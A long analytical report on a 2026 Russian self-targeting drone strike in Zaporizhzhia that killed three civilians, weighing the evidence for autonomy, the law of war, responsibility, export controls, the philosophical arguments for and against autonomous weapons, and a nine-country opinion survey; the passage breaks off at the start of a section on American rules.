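On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that the drone flew without an operator and that its software chose the exact aim point. The evidence is better than for Libya or Chasiv Yar, because Ukrainian investigators recovered onboard computers from drones of this type and could read their stored data.

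### The attack

The head of the regional administration, quoted by Irtafax (2026), said Russian drones had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, summarising the Times investigation, describes a group of about six drones. People had launched one of them towards a particular petrol station, but it failed to clear a block of flats on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

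Reports from that day differ from this account. RegioNews (2026), citing the regional administration, wrote that a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station in the evening and damaged cars. Glavnoe placed the deaths in the morning. Both reported two deaths, and the ages they gave suggest that Karpii was the third victim, who may have died later. Because drones attacked more than one station that day, some early reports may have mixed up the explosions. Investigators therefore had to match the wreckage to the right explosion, and the published accounts don't explain how they did it.

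### Russia's self-targeting drones

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made largely of plywood. A pilot normally flies it by radio. By October 2025 some Molniyas had terminal guidance, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking*. The version Russia began testing over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026 has a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

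Russia had already tried self-targeting on another drone, the V2U, which it has used in combat since February 2025. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, told Radio NV that the new Molniya's system looked very similar to the V2U's. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he suggests that Russia trained its software on the V2U and then moved it to the cheaper Molniya.

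On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Beskrestnov warned that Russia was using these Molniyas "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainska Pravda reported. The number was probably small. An interceptor manufacturer quoted by Interfax-Ukraine estimated up to ten a day, while Beskrestnov said Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds each month, or about 1,000 a day. On those figures, the self-targeting version made up at most about one per cent of the total.

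### The evidence for autonomy

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the findings that led Ukrainian officials to conclude that the drones were fully autonomous, though no single finding would be enough to establish this.

| Evidence | Who examined it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Ukrainian investigators | No pilot steered the drone by radio | A pilot could have used a fibre-optic cable |
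| No radio traffic from the group | Ukrainian air-defence officials | The same | The same |
| Onboard computer | Ukrainian investigators; Times reporters saw two from other drones, and Nvidia identified them from photographs | The drones could run image-recognition software | What the software did on this flight |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian investigators | The drone could find its way without satellites or a pilot | Who or what chose the target |
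| Code listing classes of objects | Ukrainian investigators | The software could pick out objects such as propane tanks | Which object, if any, it had picked |

A fibre-optic cable is a serious alternative explanation for the radio silence. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were flying Molniyas on such cables by September 2025, and one Russian blogger claimed a 40-kilometre cable. But such a drone would carry a spool and trail fibre across the city, and the accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike mention neither. A pilot with clear video over a cable would also have little use for stored terrain images. Together, the findings make it very likely that nobody was flying the drone.

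They are weaker evidence that software selected the target. A drone with terrain images can use them to fly to a stored position, as a Shahed does with coordinates. Only the list of object classes points to target selection on board, and only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined that code. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robotics. That is independent confirmation of the hardware, but Nvidia could not tell from a photograph what program the computer had been running.

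It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider says experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza adds that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article. If the code came only from other drones, investigators are assuming that the fatal one ran the same software. That assumption is reasonable for drones of the same model in the same city, but Russia was still testing the system and may have changed the software between flights.

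The code also doesn't show what the drone selected on 6 July. It hit a wall before it reached the petrol station, so nobody saw it turn or dive towards a tank. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes propane tanks as the "most likely" target, an inference from what the software was trained to recognise. A flight log could show whether the software had selected an object before the crash, but the accounts don't mention a log.

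Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting. She may well be right about the type of weapon, but the deaths are not evidence that its software chose the wrong target, because the drone killed people before it could attack the object it was meant to find.

Whether "fully autonomous" is the right term depends partly on how much choice the software had. People chose the petrol station. If the code allowed the drone to attack only propane tanks, the software had little left to choose, and planners who had studied the station could have predicted what it would hit. If the code also allowed attacks on cars or people, the software could have chosen between very different targets. Investigators could settle this by publishing the list of permitted targets, though they may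 be reluctant to show Russia what they have learned.

Russian sources provide no independent confirmation. On 1 July, Life.ru (2026) presented the antenna-less Molniya as a technical advance, and in September Lenta.ru (2026) reported that Molniyas find and hit targets autonomously, but both were repeating Beskrestnov's statements.

### What human approval could have prevented

Humans decided to attack a petrol station, and the attack was part of a pattern. Russian drones attacked four stations in the Sumy region on the night of 3 July, according to Radio Svoboda (2026). They struck one station twice, and the second strike fatally injured a man there after the station had stopped serving customers. Three days after the Zaporizhzhia deaths, a drone hit another station in the city and killed one person, Censor.net (2026) reported. If a Russian operator had to approve the Zaporizhzhia strike,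 she would have been approving what commanders had already ordered. She could have refused when she saw people at the station, but the repeated attacks give little reason to expect that she would have.

Requiring approval would have made more difference to the choice of which object to hit at the station. Someone would have had to confirm the tank on camera, which required a link that Ukrainian jamming might well have cut. If Russia had required drones to call off the attack when the link failed, the jamming might have saved the three people even if nobody in the Russian unit had reconsidered. Russia instead removed the link, so the attack could not be called off.

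The immediate cause of the deaths was that the drone failed to clear the building. Approving a target does not include checking the route to it. A pilot with live video might have steered round the flats, but Beskrestnov has noted that the radio link to a Molniya tends to disappear near the ground, where a pilot would have needed it. Developers could have looked for this fault over empty land. Testing the drone on the way to a petrol station put the people living along its route at risk from any failure.

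Better obstacle avoidance would not have made the attack acceptable. If the drone had reached the propane tanks, the fire might have killed more people than the explosion at the wall did. Of the three decisions and failures, choosing the petrol station mattered most, and anyone could have seen the danger of that choice without understanding the software.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

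Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war and decide what is a legitimate target. In Zaporizhzhia, though, people had already decided that a petrol station was a legitimate target. The software could compare a camera image with objects it was trained on, but this does not involve judging whether an attack is lawful.

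A public petrol station is normally a civilian object. It could become a military objective if it were fuelling army vehicles and its destruction offered a definite military advantage, but Russia would need information about that particular station to show this. Russia has published none, and the accounts of the Times investigation include no Russian explanation of the strike. In May, according to Rambler (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russian forces attack only "military or near-military" objects. The law has no "near-military" category that would make a civilian petrol station a lawful target. Without evidence of military use, the attack violated the duty of distinction, regardless of how the drone was guided.

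Even if the station had been a lawful target, the attack would have been hard to justify as proportionate. The commander had to weigh the military value of one station's fuel against the expected harm to customers, staff and residents of the nearby flats, including from burning propane. The drone could not have updated that assessment when people came out of a shop or took cover beside a wall.

The duty of precaution also raises the questions of whether the unit could have attacked when the station was empty, whether it knew how often these drones hit buildings, and whether it had a weapon that someone could redirect after launch. An army may lawfully use a weapon that it cannot recall, such as an artillery shell. But an experimental drone that has to find its own way between blocks of flats is much less predictable than a shell, so there was more reason to keep it away from the flats.

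Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and set plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets may save a petrol station, but it is hard to predict where a drone that no longer recognises its target will go.

### Who is responsible

On the day of the attack, Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for violating the laws of war and for intentional killing. They have preliminary evidence about the unit but have not publicly named a suspect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian assessments point to Russia's 50th Varyag brigade as the main operator of the self-targeting Molniya. A second formation, Rubicon, works alongside the brigade, so the report does not establish who launched the drone on 6 July.

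The person who launched the drone may have known only a set of coordinates, or may have known that they marked a public petrol station. If he knew about the station, having been ordered to launch would be a poor defence. Prosecutors would not need to prove that he knew which tank the software would choose, because he had sent an explosive weapon to a civilian site.

The case against the commander may be stronger. Someone decided to attack petrol stations and to use an experimental weapon over a city. Orders, target lists and messages could prove both decisions, even if the fatal drone's computer no longer existed. If the commander had also seen reports of drones hitting buildings, the crash would be harder to describe as an unforeseeable accident.

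The developers' responsibility depends on what they knew. Fuel tanks can be military targets, so training software to recognise them does not by itself show an intention to attack civilians. The case against the developers would be stronger if they had prepared the drone to attack public petrol stations, or had supplied it for use over a city after tests showed that it could not avoid buildings. Nvidia made the computer, but no one has shown that it had any part in the targeting software.

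Russia is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court ever identifies the individuals. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". This is understandable as a warning, but taken literally it could help the commander who chose the petrol station. (Cases in which nobody made such a clear decision are harder.)

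### Cheap computers and export controls

The cheapest versions of the Jetson Orin cost $249. According to Tom's Hardware, American export controls cover the AI chips used in data centres but not these small modules. Exporting them to Russia for military use is still illegal, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia says that it does not sell them in Russia, but that many resellers offer used ones and that it cannot track its products after sale.

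Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four kinds of Russian weapon: the Molniya, the V2U, an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile. The Insider reports that the module in the missile dates from March 2025, long after Western countries imposed sweeping restrictions. Russia was therefore not just using up old stock. The Times found "Made in China" stamped on the circuit board holding a drone's computer. The stamp is a clue to the supply route but doesn't show who sold the computer to Russia. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

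Export controls are difficult to enforce against small purchases. Ten self-targeting Molniyas a day would need 3,650 computers a year, worth about $900,000 at the lowest price. A few resellers could buy that many in small batches without attracting much attention. Fitting one to each of 30,000 Molniyas a month would take 360,000 a year, worth about $90 million, which would be much easier to notice. Export controls probably can't stop Russia from experimenting, but they might make it slower and more expensive to put the software on every drone. Manufacturers and distributors could help by checking bulk buyers and recording serial numbers. If they succeeded, Russia might switch to Chinese computers, perhaps with some loss of performance.

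In response to the strike, US Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify before Congress, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips*. By the autumn, Talking Points Memo reported that senators of both parties wanted tighter controls, though much of their concern was about China obtaining Nvidia's most advanced chips. A law covering only those chips would not affect a $249 module.

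Mykhailo Fedorov, by then no longer Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had also tested its own fully autonomous system, against fuel storage and military equipment in Crimea. This goes further than his remarks in July, but it is still one official's account. Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks have been reported.

Armed groups without a state's resources could afford the computer too. They would still need a reliable aircraft, explosives, suitable training images and people who could make the software work outside a laboratory. Even Russia, with thousands of flights to learn from, produced a drone that hit a block of flats. But a group willing to kill anyone in a city needs far less accuracy than an army trying to destroy one particular radar, so a crude system could be dangerous long before it was good enough for most armies. Arms sales may spread the technology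 sooner than home-made copies. Euromaidan Press reports that Rostec, Russia's state arms conglomerate, offered the Molniya for export in June, without making clear whether buyers could get the self-targeting version.

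## Arguments for and against letting a weapon choose its target

The drone strike on Zaporizhzhia was wrong mainly because people chose to attack a petrol station, so it is little help in deciding whether an army that tries to obey the law should let a weapon choose its own targets. Roboticists and philosophers were debating that question long before anyone reported such an attack. Most of their arguments are stronger for some targets than for others.

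### Jamming, speed and the safety of soldiers

The military case for autonomy starts with the fact that a remotely controlled weapon needs a communications link, which can be limited or lost. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, sets out the case fully in *Robots and Respect*. Long-range drones send so much data by satellite that bandwidth limits how many can fly at once, and few states have the satellites. In a war between major powers, those satellites would be among the first targets. Submarines must stay silent to avoid detection, which largely rules out controlling unmanned ones remotely. An autonomous weapon could keep fighting in all these conditions.

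Most attacks don't need a weapon that can choose its target, because stored coordinates or terminal guidance will do. The weapon has to choose only when the target is mobile and the link fails before anyone has seen the target. Radars and missile launchers deep behind the front often meet both conditions, and armies badly want to destroy them. Jamming is therefore a good argument for letting a weapon choose its target in a narrow class of attacks.

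The argument from speed is that people are too slow for some kinds of combat. In a fight between aircraft, victory may depend on combining information from several sources within seconds, and Sparrow thinks that in future only autonomous weapons may react fast enough to survive. The argument is weaker when the attacker controls the timing. A commander planning a raid can often postpone the decision, and may be able to wait until a market has closed, whereas a ship under missile attack has to respond at once. Some targets, such as a launcher that fires and drives off, leave within minutes, but that is usually long enough for a person to look at one picture, unless many pictures arrive together.

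Autonomy could also keep more soldiers out of danger, since many drone pilots work within reach of enemy drones. A weapon that needs no pilot would help an army that is short of people. Sparrow adds that operators get bored and tired, which causes accidents, and that their training, pay and medical care are expensive.

But remote control already provides much of this protection. The operators who attacked the school in Kupiansk were in a city far from the front. Replacing them with software would have saved labour but hardly any Ukrainian lives, and people near the target would have borne the risk of its mistakes. Sparrow also warns that governments may go to war more readily if they risk none of their own troops. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* (Sheehan, 2025) raises a similar concern about autonomous weapons. But as Sparrow acknowledges, this concern also applies to piloted drones, so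 it can't show that autonomy is worse.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually treat people more humanely in war than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It could have better sensors than a person and combine more information before attacking. It need not explain away evidence that contradicts its expectations, as the crew of the USS Vincennes may have done in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report violations, and its presence might deter some violations.

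Arkin supports the comparison by citing a US military survey, published in 2006, of soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted to needlessly damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking a non-combatant. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

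The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of the law, but it doesn't measure how often they kill unlawfully or show how a machine would behave in their place. Comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers on the ground also overstates the case for autonomy. A pilot ten kilometres from her robot is in far less danger than those soldiers, so she, like an autonomous weapon, can hold fire when unsure. Arkin's point about self-protection is therefore an argument for unmanned weapons, including remotely piloted ones. His points about emotion and speed are more specific to autonomy.

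Anger is only one cause of atrocities. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes genocide, punishing a population and gaining a military advantage. Commanders can adopt any of these as a policy, and a machine without anger would still carry out their orders, while a soldier might refuse or tell a journalist.

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from breaking the law. Sparrow objects that ethics is not a set of clear rules with a fixed order of priority, and that a machine cannot apply ideas such as intention and legitimacy without understanding them. In practice, a government that wanted to attack civilians could also leave the governor out or change its settings.

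Arkin acknowledged several unsolved problems, including putting the law into a form that machines could use, telling combatants from non-combatants, and making clear who was responsible. His argument supports doing research, but to justify using such a weapon, an army would need to show that the weapon made fewer unlawful attacks than piloted drones in similar conditions. The accounts of Libya, Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia contain no such comparison.

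If an army did show this, Arkin would think the weapon worth having even though it still made some mistakes. Sparrow disagrees, because an army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others usually kill three. Soldiers can obey the law, so he thinks we can reasonably expect them to do so every time, even though they seldom manage it.

Sparrow is right that a better average does not excuse negligence. But if an attack is necessary and lawful, and a commander has only two weapons, it is hard to defend choosing the one that will probably kill more civilians. A lower error rate would be a strong reason to use an autonomous weapon, provided that the commander had also considered a piloted weapon and not attacking at all, since leaving those options out can make almost any weapon look humane. Sparrow makes a related point about the claim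 that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to Pakistani army operations. They may well have, but they were choosing between two threats to their lives, so their preference was not free consent to either.

### Distinction, proportionality and the base rate

Noel Sharkey (2019), a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, doubts that machines can make the judgements the law requires. He warned against giving decisions over life and death to "machines that are not bright enough to be called stupid", and expected armies to introduce them bit by bit, with little notice.

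Sparrow's examples show why distinction is difficult. A weapon that targets armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from any angle and in poor light. Recognizing a rifle is not enough, because many men carry rifles without taking part in a war, and peacekeepers may be in the area. A weapon that targets tanks may encounter children climbing on an old one in a playground. A badly wounded soldier on the ground can look like one lying in ambush.

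To decide whether an attack is proportionate, the weapon would have to count the civilians nearby and weigh their lives against the military advantage. That advantage depends on how the enemy will respond, whether another chance to attack will come, and whether a less destructive method would achieve the same result. Sparrow finds it difficult to imagine a computer judging this without human-level intelligence.

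Defenders of autonomy can reply that the task is much easier in some settings. Sparrow agrees that anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets, and that aircraft, tanks and air defences are relatively easy to tell from civilian objects. A commander can also assess proportionality in advance if the area is small and well known. Image recognition has improved since he wrote in 2016, but even a highly accurate system can make many wrongful attacks when most of the people present are civilians.

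In a hypothetical example, five of the 50 people in a street are soldiers. The software flags 95 per cent of soldiers as targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. On average, it flags 4.75 soldiers (5 × 0.95) and 2.25 civilians (45 × 0.05). About a third of the people it flags are therefore civilians, although its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. If the errors are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that it flags at least one civilian.

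| People present | Civilians wrongly flagged | Soldiers selected, on average | Civilians selected, on average | Civilians as a share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 soldiers, 45 civilians | 5% | 4.75 | 2.25 | 32% |
| 5 soldiers, 45 civilians | 1% | 4.75 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 1 soldier, 99 civilians | 5% | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% |
| 45 soldiers, 5 civilians | 5% | 42.75 | 0.25 | 0.6% |
| 5 soldiers, no civilians | 5% | 4.75 | 0 | 0% |

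The share of civilians among the people selected depends on who is in the street as well as on the software. If no civilians are present, the same program selects no civilians. To cut the share to one in 100 in the original street, developers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from one civilian in 20 to about one in 940.

An army can therefore make a mediocre program much safer by using it where there are no civilians, but it has to know that there are none. After a warning to leave, some people stay because they are ill, old or looking after someone who is, and the law still protects them. Some attacks may be unlawful even where there are no civilians. If one of the five soldiers is too badly wounded to fight and the software cannot detect this, a fifth of the people it selects are protected from attack.

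A human check could greatly reduce the share of civilians among those attacked. Suppose an operator reviews everyone the software selects, and rejects nine in ten of the civilians and, by mistake, one in ten of the soldiers. That leaves 4.275 soldiers and 0.225 civilians, which lowers the civilian share from about one in three to one in 20. The operator can achieve this only if she has evidence the software did not use and resists automation bias.

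A frightened soldier could do worse than the software in this example. One who mistook one civilian in ten for an enemy would select 4.5 civilians on average in the same street, twice as many as the software. To compare soldiers and software fairly, an army would need to measure both error rates in places like the one it intends to attack.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons and clearly wanted to surrender. In his example the aircraft acts deliberately and for a reason, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners, and not because of a malfunction. A person who did this would be charged with war crimes.

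Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The designers built the machine to make its own decisions, so they did not choose this attack. The commander sent it into action but did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. It is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. Sparrow concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, which leaves a responsibility gap. Since he believes that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, he thinks it would be wrong to use such weapons. One reason for the requirement is respect, because dead soldiers' families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. Another is practical, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute.

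Kevin Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomy", which philosophers take to include moral agency and free will, as Arkin (2017) points out in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Sparrow's aircraft has something close to both, but the Zaporizhzhia drone had neither, and the people who sent it to a petrol station are the obvious ones to blame. In his 2016 article, Sparrow himself suspects that the argument depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy, and accepts that some weapons in early development may have no agency.

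The remaining case is weapons that are unpredictable but are not agents. *Warfare* suggests that it may make more sense to blame the operator who chose to use such a weapon than the weapon itself, but acknowledges that blaming her for something she could not predict may seem unfair. Her blame depends largely on what she knew. If she knew from tests that a third of the people the weapon selected in a crowded street would be civilians, releasing it there was reckless. If its developers had hidden those results from her, much of the blame shifts to them. If nobody could predict what the weapon would do, an operator who knew that should not have released it.

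There is still nobody to blame when everyone took reasonable care but the weapon killed someone unlawfully. This can happen with an artillery shell too, and Sparrow accepts that war involves accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons for which this is the usual result. Good testing and narrow limits could make such cases rare.

When a weapon chooses its own target, it may be much harder to prove who was responsible for an unlawful killing. A machine has no guilty mind, so a prosecutor would have to establish what each of perhaps dozens of people knew, including programmers, testers and staff officers. If the drone's records were destroyed with it, it may be impossible to tell recklessness from bad luck. This responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to refuse any weapon whose makers cannot explain its errors or preserve its records, though it is a weak reason to ban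 every autonomous weapon.

### The argument from human dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a machine should not decide whether a person dies, however accurate it is. Unlike Sharkey's objection, this one does not depend on the limits of current software.

Sparrow bases a version of the argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. A soldier who considers whether the man in front of him might be a civilian, or might be surrendering, recognises that the man may have a right not to be attacked. When software selects the man, nobody has considered him, and Sparrow writes that in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether he should live or die.

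But Sparrow also sees a serious difficulty, which is that an officer can use a robot as a tool to kill people she has not identified, as armies already do with other weapons. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If using those weapons can be compatible with respect for the enemy, it is hard to see why using an autonomous drone could not be.

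He answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet almost everyone considers it a crime because of the contempt it expresses. He argues that if most people feel the same about sending a robot to kill, then doing so is disrespectful. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory.

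The response is persuasive when autonomous weapons are compared with artillery, which also kills people nobody has looked at, but less so when they are compared with piloted drones. The two Russians who held up a cardboard sign survived because an operator could see it and decide not to attack. Removing the operator takes away the chance to appeal to another person, which is a real loss even if people under artillery fire never had it. Someone who accepts the argument from dignity may also have to object to much other long-range killing, a consistent position but a much more demanding one than opposing only autonomous weapons.

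### Failures that happen quickly and all at once

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre worries that autonomous weapons could all fail in the same way, and very fast. Comparisons between machines and people usually rely on average error rates, which can hide this danger.

Suppose that an army has 100 operators, and each meets one ambulance of an unfamiliar type. Each has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a missile launcher. On average they make one mistake, and the chance that all 100 are mistaken is practically zero. Suppose the army instead uses 100 drones running the same program, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes them attack that type of ambulance. The average is still one mistaken attack, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the drones attack no ambulances and a 1 per cent chance that they attack all 100. An operator who realises her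 mistake can also warn the others, whereas the drones might complete all their attacks within a minute.

Such a failure is most dangerous between two hostile states that are not yet at war. If one state's drones mistake a patrol for an attack and open fire, the other state's automatic defences may fire back, and each side's software may then classify the other's fire as a further attack. This could happen even if all the software worked as programmed. A government can explain one mistaken shot, but its rival may not believe that a hundred shots in a minute were an accident. The attacks in Libya and Ukraine took place in wars already under way, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely this kind of escalation is.

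People also start wars by mistake, and adding operators does not guarantee that they will decide independently. Both Patriot crews in 2003 relied on the same kind of system, and a false track misled several units at once. But people usually act on an error more slowly than machines do, which gives their leaders time to call one another.

Human supervision is a poor safeguard against fast failures. Sheehan notes that systems working at "machine speed" may act too quickly for operators to intervene. Limits that don't depend on someone noticing the problem are more reliable. For example, a commander could make each group of drones stop after two attacks until a person has reviewed both. But a government that fears its rival has no such limits will be tempted to drop its own.

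### Radars, vehicles and people

The case for autonomy is strongest for attacks on air-defence radars, which are comparatively easy to identify and often stand where jamming is heavy. Responsibility is fairly easy to trace if a commander has specified one kind of radar in one area. The argument from dignity has less force because the target is an object, though the attack may kill the crew. Whether an attack is proportionate still depends on who lives nearby. The risk of escalation may be greater than for other targets, because a state that suddenly loses its radars may assume that bombers or missiles are about to follow.

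Vehicles vary more in how easy they are to recognise. Tanks and self-propelled guns have distinctive shapes and heat patterns, but an army lorry can closely resemble a civilian one. If 45 of the 50 lorries in an area are civilian, about a third of those chosen by software with the same error rates as in the street example will be civilian. A tank is easier to recognise, but its crew may have abandoned it or be trying to surrender. Sparrow gives the similar case of a warship so damaged that the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. The ship is no longer a threat, but its radar or infrared profile may not have changed.

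All the objections apply to attacks on people. Civilians may look like soldiers, soldiers may be wounded or surrendering, and nobody looks at the person before the weapon kills him. The military benefit is usually smaller too, because a soldier on foot is rarely as valuable a target as a radar, and piloted drones already attack soldiers in large numbers. An army under heavy jamming would still gain something from autonomous attacks on people, but it would rely on software for the judgements software makes worst. The arguments support a ban on these attacks much more strongly than a ban on every autonomous weapon.

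### Limits on target, area and time

An army can restrict what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long, as a middle course between approving every attack and letting the weapon search freely. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), published by the US Army War College, proposes four pillars for using such weapons: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Restriction depends on the other three, because limits do little good if nobody has tested whether the weapon keeps to them, if it is unclear who may release it, or if investigators can't find out afterwards who released it.

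Limiting the target type helps most when the permitted type looks or sounds unlike anything civilian. "A radar transmitting this signal" is a much safer instruction than "a military vehicle". The enemy can respond by switching the radar off, and the weapon should then abandon the attack instead of searching for a similar target.

Limiting where and how long a weapon can search reduces the number of civilian objects it meets. Suppose, for illustration, that six civilian lorries an hour enter the search area and the software mistakes 5 per cent of them for targets. In half an hour the weapon would meet three lorries and make 0.15 mistakes on average, while in 12 hours it would meet 72 and make 3.6. Sparrow thinks that confining weapons to a carefully drawn "kill box" could greatly reduce unlawful attacks, but he still thinks recognising enemies who can no longer fight is a profound problem.

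The power to abort depends on a working link, so it is least reliable under jamming, which is often the reason for using an autonomous weapon. A timer that ends the search needs no link, but it can't respond to an ambulance that arrives before the time is up.

Some designers would have the weapon contact its operator only when it is unsure. Sparrow objects that this gives up much of the weapon's speed and its independence from a communications link. He also argues that if we can't trust a machine to judge the ethics of an attack, we can't trust it to recognise when that judgement is doubtful. This second objection is convincing for proportionality but less so for identification, because software can measure how closely an object matches its training images and reject poor matches. Even so, the software may assign high confidence to a wrong identification when it encounters something new,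 so the operator should not assume the weapon is right because it hasn't made contact.

Limiting the area and time in which a weapon can search could make an attack on a radar in an empty area about as predictable as many attacks that armies already carry out. These limits would help much less if the weapon were searching for soldiers in a town, because even a short search of a small area would include many civilians.

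### What people in nine countries think

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos interviewed them online between late January and early March 2026, using quotas for age, sex and region. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, with a progressively smaller human role within each group. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

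The fully autonomous system received the lowest average rating in every country, but the average was still above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except Britain. Participants also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives their average answers.

| Country | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
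|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. On average, people strongly agreed with a rule against machines deciding life and death, yet in most national samples they gave a mildly favourable rating to a machine that appears to break it. The wording probably explains part of this, because the item describes a "defence system" and "enemy units", which may suggest shooting down missiles more than hunting a soldier through a village. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked more principled opposition.

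In one survey, views of AI in general predicted support for military AI better than anything else measured. Support across six military uses rose by 0.45 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society, and by 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to autonomous killing had almost no association with support across all six uses, but it was clearly associated with lower ratings for the fully autonomous system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may have feared that rivals would use it anyway, though a survey taken at one time can't establish the reason.

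The averages may overstate acceptance, because the 1,097 people who rated none of the six uses tended to be more strongly opposed to autonomous killing. Most of them had chosen "cannot assess". The share who chose it for every use ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. Comparisons between countries are only approximate, since people in different countries may use the scale differently.

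These opinions matter for legitimacy. A democratic government fights in its citizens' name and with their money, so it owes them an explanation if it uses a weapon that many consider wrong. Soldiers may also be reluctant to use it, and allies reluctant to supply it. Sparrow's argument from dignity also relies on widespread revulsion at killing by machines, and would lose much of its support if people came to accept such weapons. The survey does not show that they have, because it did not ask about a machine that selects individual people to kill.

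Public opinion cannot settle whether using these weapons is right. The participants did not know how often a particular weapon would mistake a civilian for a soldier, and their answers might change if they did. The sample also included no countries where a war was being fought, such as Ukraine, so it missed many of the people most likely to live where these weapons would search. Even a large majority in favour would not make it right to release such a weapon in a street where a third of the people it targeted would be civilians.

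## National rules in the United States, Ukraine and Britain

For now, an army that wants to let a weapon choose its own targets has to follow international humanitarian law and its own government's rules. The United States has published its rules in detail. Ukraine reportedly forbids AI from making the final decision to attack, and Britain is reportedly considering letting AI choose targets, but both reports are hard to check.

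### What the American directive requires

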